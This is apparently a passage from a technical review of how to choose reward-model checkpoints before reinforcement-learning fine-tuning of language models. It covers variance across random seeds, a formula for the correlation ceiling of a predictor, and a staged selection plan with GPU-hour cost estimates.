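A similar problem affects the choice of a starting policy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) ran RL from three checkpoints from the supervised fine-tuning of a 30-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint from epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than the one from epoch 8, but its RL run collapsed. During RL, the mismatch between the token probabilities computed for generating responses and those computed for training was about five times larger for the epoch 16 checkpoint.

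### Random variation between RL runs

Repeating an RL run with a different random seed changes the result, which limits how accurate any predictor can appear. *QLPO* (2026) ran GRPO with three seeds on each of two models. The standard deviation of average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for the other. Average response length varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the mean. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 on mathematics benchmarks, and three runs of a PPO variant averaged 50.4, 51.2 and 50.9.

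These runs used checkable answers. Learned reward models can add more variation. Shang and colleagues found that one reward model damaged a Llama policy by very different amounts in three runs. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments with text formulas, the gain from a second run typically differed from the first run's by 12% to 17%, depending on the algorithm.

A policy's measured quality can also change quickly within a run. In Raychev and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned Thinking judge with the original, the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge led by 163 Elo at step 450 but trailed by 41 at step 460. A developer who compared the two judges at a single step could have found either one better.

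Suppose the checkpoints' true RL results, averaged over many seeds, have a standard deviation of $s_T$, and single runs vary around them with a standard deviation of $s_N$. If a researcher tests a predictor against the average of $k$ runs per checkpoint, the highest correlation it can be expected to reach is

$$c_{\max}=\frac{s_T}{\sqrt{s_T^2+s_N^2/k}}$$

With $s_T=0.4$ points and $s_N=0.5$ points, even a perfect predictor of the true results would have an expected correlation of only 0.62 with the results of single runs. Averaging three runs per checkpoint would raise this limit to 0.81, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.93. If anything, the value for $s_T$ is too high, because the PPO results of Malik and colleagues' nine good reward models had a standard deviation of 0.39 with the noise included.

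Small true differences also leave less to gain from choosing well. If the true results of 20 checkpoints follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best is on average about 0.75 points above the mean. Choosing with a predictor that has a correlation of 0.34 with the true results would gain about 0.25 points over a random pick. The gain could be larger if some checkpoints cause a policy to collapse, because avoiding one of those matters more than finding the best.

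### An illustration with 20 checkpoints

A developer could combine the available measurements in stages, as in successive halving, but limit the early rounds to measurements that need little compute. The following plan is an untested illustration that assumes a reward model and a policy with 8 billion parameters each.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out comparisons and keep 12 checkpoints. With 2,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about one point, so a gap of less than two points is a poor reason to drop a checkpoint.
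2. Sample 16 responses from the starting policy to each of 1,000 prompts planned for RL. Compute reward variance on ten responses to each of 500 prompts, with the scores on a common scale, and drop the four checkpoints with the lowest variance.
3. Have an independent judge grade all 16,000 responses, then compare the remaining eight checkpoints by best-of-16 and keep three. If the top three come from almost the same point in training, replace one or two with good checkpoints from elsewhere in the run.
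4. Train the policy against each of the three for a quarter of the full run, with two seeds each. Grade the policies with the same judge, and continue one run with the best checkpoint.

Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark took about eight minutes for a typical reward model of this size, and that each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. The estimates below use those figures and assume that producing and grading the responses takes another 10 GPU-hours.

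| Stage | Checkpoints tested | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 | 2.7 |
| Producing and grading responses | – | 10 |
| Reward variance | 12 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Short RL runs | 3 | 1,152 |
| Finishing one run | 1 | 576 |

The total is about 1,744 GPU-hours, compared with 15,360 for a separate full RL run for each checkpoint. The steps before the short runs take about 16 GPU-hours, or 2% of one full run, because the checkpoints all score the same responses. In PPO, generating new responses takes more than 95% of the training time, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

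The short runs are harder to justify. Training with any reasonable checkpoint would take 768 GPU-hours, so the plan more than doubles the compute. With the variation assumed above, using two short runs per checkpoint to pick the best of three would gain about 0.25 points on average, even if short runs predicted full ones perfectly apart from the noise. The main reason to do them is to catch a checkpoint that damages the policy. One seed per checkpoint may be enough for that, and would halve the compute for this stage.

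No study appears to have tested this sequence, and the evidence for each stage comes mostly from reward models that differ more than checkpoints of one run do. Accuracy and best-of-16 can expose clearly bad reward models but haven't reliably ranked similar ones. The case for dropping checkpoints with low variance rests on Razin and colleagues' theorem and a few small experiments. Short runs have predicted the results of longer ones for stable training recipes, as in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, but they can badly misrank reward models. The order of the stages and the number of checkpoints kept at each are guesses.

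Another option is to average several checkpoints instead of choosing one. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), which trains reward models for image generation, found that combining checkpoints saved at regular intervals generally worked better than using a single one. It tested the reward models by using them to select images, not for RL. For language models, averaging the scores of five checkpoints requires running all five on every response. If generation takes 95% of training time and scoring takes at most the other 5%, this would lengthen an RL run by no more than about 20%, far less than the short runs in the plan above would add.
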